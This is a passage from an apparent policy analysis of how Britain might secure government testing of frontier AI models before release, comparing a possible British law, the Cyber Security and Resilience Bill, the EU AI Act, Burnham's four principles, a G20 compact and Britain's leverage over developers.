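| Mythos 5.1 | Partly | Direct use limited to American organisations, but Claude Enterprise customers could use it through a security product |
| A model that a company uses only for its own research | No | No sale or use in Britain |
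| A Chinese open-weight model | On paper | Anyone can download it, and the developer may have no British business to fine |

Such a law would therefore have reached the model that started the dispute only indirectly. Parliament could close part of that gap by covering products that rely on a restricted model as well as the model itself.

A law about sale in Britain can require a test before the British launch, but not before an earlier launch abroad. A developer could release a model in the United States, submit it to the institute the same day and open it to British customers a month later. Ministers would get their test before the British release, but for that month criminals abroad would have the model and British defenders would not. Any duty would need to encourage companies to submit models before their first launch anywhere, perhaps by promising a quick British decision to those that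 do.

British law has the most power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Strict rules would therefore most burden the developer with the largest stake in Britain, and Google could respond by moving sensitive work to California.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The only relevant bill before Parliament in the autumn was about cyber security. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, requires firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises fines. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Ministers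 could use that power to keep a supplier out of British infrastructure, but not to make a developer give the institute access to an unreleased model.

On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. This matches what ministers had said a week earlier, that they were looking for ways to identify serious incidents and near misses (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

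Smith reads the same clause much more broadly. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its platforms, make it test its own models and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that Parliament would have about one day to scrutinise all this.

Both descriptions can be right, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. Either way, the power depends on a British essential service using the model. It might give the institute access to a developer's systems after launch, but it seems poorly suited to obtaining a model that no customer has yet. Reynolds's interview also suggests that ministers do not intend to use it that way. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass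 the bill.

### What the EU requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act is one example of a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Any developer that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

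Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can ask for source code as well as ordinary access. The Act does not require every developer to give its model to a government before launch. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. It gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. They are most useful once a model is on the market, when the British institute needs the least help.

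The Act covers testing before release mainly through the July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no one suitable. Under the code, 20 working days is considered enough for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

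So the EU expects developers to get outside testing and backs that expectation with a legal threat, but it doesn't reserve the testing for governments. A developer can satisfy the code by hiring a private evaluator, which gives the public an independent check but gives governments no early warning of their own. Britain, by contrast, has had a state laboratory with deep access to some models but no legal right to access any of them. The European approach would not have secured Mythos 5.1 for a government tester, since Anthropic was not offering the model to foreign partners, but it would have made it harder for a company to launch a widely sold model without an outside test.

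### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees, that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. He had just received the institute directors' warning that AI might outpace human control. He put forward four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published with the rest of the exchange:

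- People should keep control of AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should serve good ends, with powerful models in the hands of good actors.

The third goes furthest beyond current practice, because Burnham described the experts as "potentially embedded within the AI labs". An expert inside a company could watch a model during training and see how staff used it before launch. This would address two weaknesses of the current tests, which come late and depend on what the developer chooses to show. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants.

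Those inspectors, however, have a legal right to be there, whereas a company can ask an expert it has invited to leave. Burnham did not say who would employ the experts or whether companies would have to admit them. Long postings also make inspectors sympathetic to their hosts, which is one reason the American regulator rotates them. A British official inside a Californian laboratory would also be a foreign national with close access to an unreleased model, which the June export order restricted, so the American government would have to agree to the posting, or at least not object.

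The official text, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day, keeps the independent experts but drops the phrase about embedding them. It offers the companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly, and that even they were worried about the pace and wanted governments to intervene. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

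Six days later Reynolds rejected compulsory tests. The two positions are consistent only if independent checking remains voluntary, at least until other countries act.

### The G20 plan

Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI based on the four principles. He had spoken of a "global code" at the Labour conference. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the presidency changes hands. Burnham will host the summit in Manchester next November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* At home, he is creating and will chair a cabinet committee on AI.

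A G20 agreement would cover nearly every frontier developer, because the United States, China and the EU are all members. It would also address Reynolds's complaint that one country cannot act alone. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. Trump has opposed global AI rules, and he could block a compact or agree only to wording as loose as Bletchley Park's. Byrne's committee wants a convention on AI safety, which could bind the countries that joined it. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027.

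Even a strong compact would need national laws to give it effect. If each government waits for the others before drafting its own, there will be nothing ready to sign up to. A British bill could serve as a model, with its main duties taking effect only when, say, the EU or the United States adopted similar ones. That would answer much of Reynolds's objection to acting alone.

### Britain's bargaining power

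In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, argued in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that a middle-sized country gains leverage by making itself "an indispensable partner" (Kendall, 2026). She named the institute as one of Britain's strengths because it had just verified Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

The institute is useful to the companies but not indispensable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before release, and to Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which other national institutes and American evaluators have adopted. They also think it can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with METR and several private firms as its outside testers, and anyone can keep using Inspect even if Britain loses access to the models. The institute's knowledge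 of weapons is harder to replace, though the American government has such knowledge too.

Partnerships with other countries give Britain some extra leverage. Britain chairs the international network of AI institutes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced an agreement in May under which the British and Australian institutes share information on what models can do, work on evaluation methods and may exchange staff. Burnham has now offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. If several governments agreed to rely on one British test, a company could satisfy them all at once, and withholding a model would offend more than one customer. But Washington would have more reason to worry about leaks with each additional government that saw the results.

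British customers are valuable to the AI companies, but the EU's economy is roughly five times larger, and even the EU's cyber security agency could not keep its place in the queue for Mythos in June. Britain also depends on American models. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, which somebody found in October with OpenAI's tools. A country that lost access to such tools would be slower to find flaws in its own systems. Kendall's £500 million fund for British AI companies may reduce this dependence over many years, but it will not produce a rival to Anthropic or OpenAI before the next few launches.

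These strengths give Britain more influence over companies than over the White House. A developer may value the institute's tests, its British customers and a good reputation in London. The US government cares much less about these, and in June it gave Britain no exemption from the export order. Britain has more to offer Washington in intelligence and defence, where the two countries already depend on each other, and it could raise the issue of access through the planned partnership on protecting infrastructure.

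Reynolds may have weakened his own side by publicly ruling out a law. Companies have more reason to keep a voluntary promise when they think breaking it could lead to a law, and Narayan had preserved that threat in September by ruling nothing out. A minister could decline to legislate for now and still say what would change the government's mind, such as a second model withheld without explanation.
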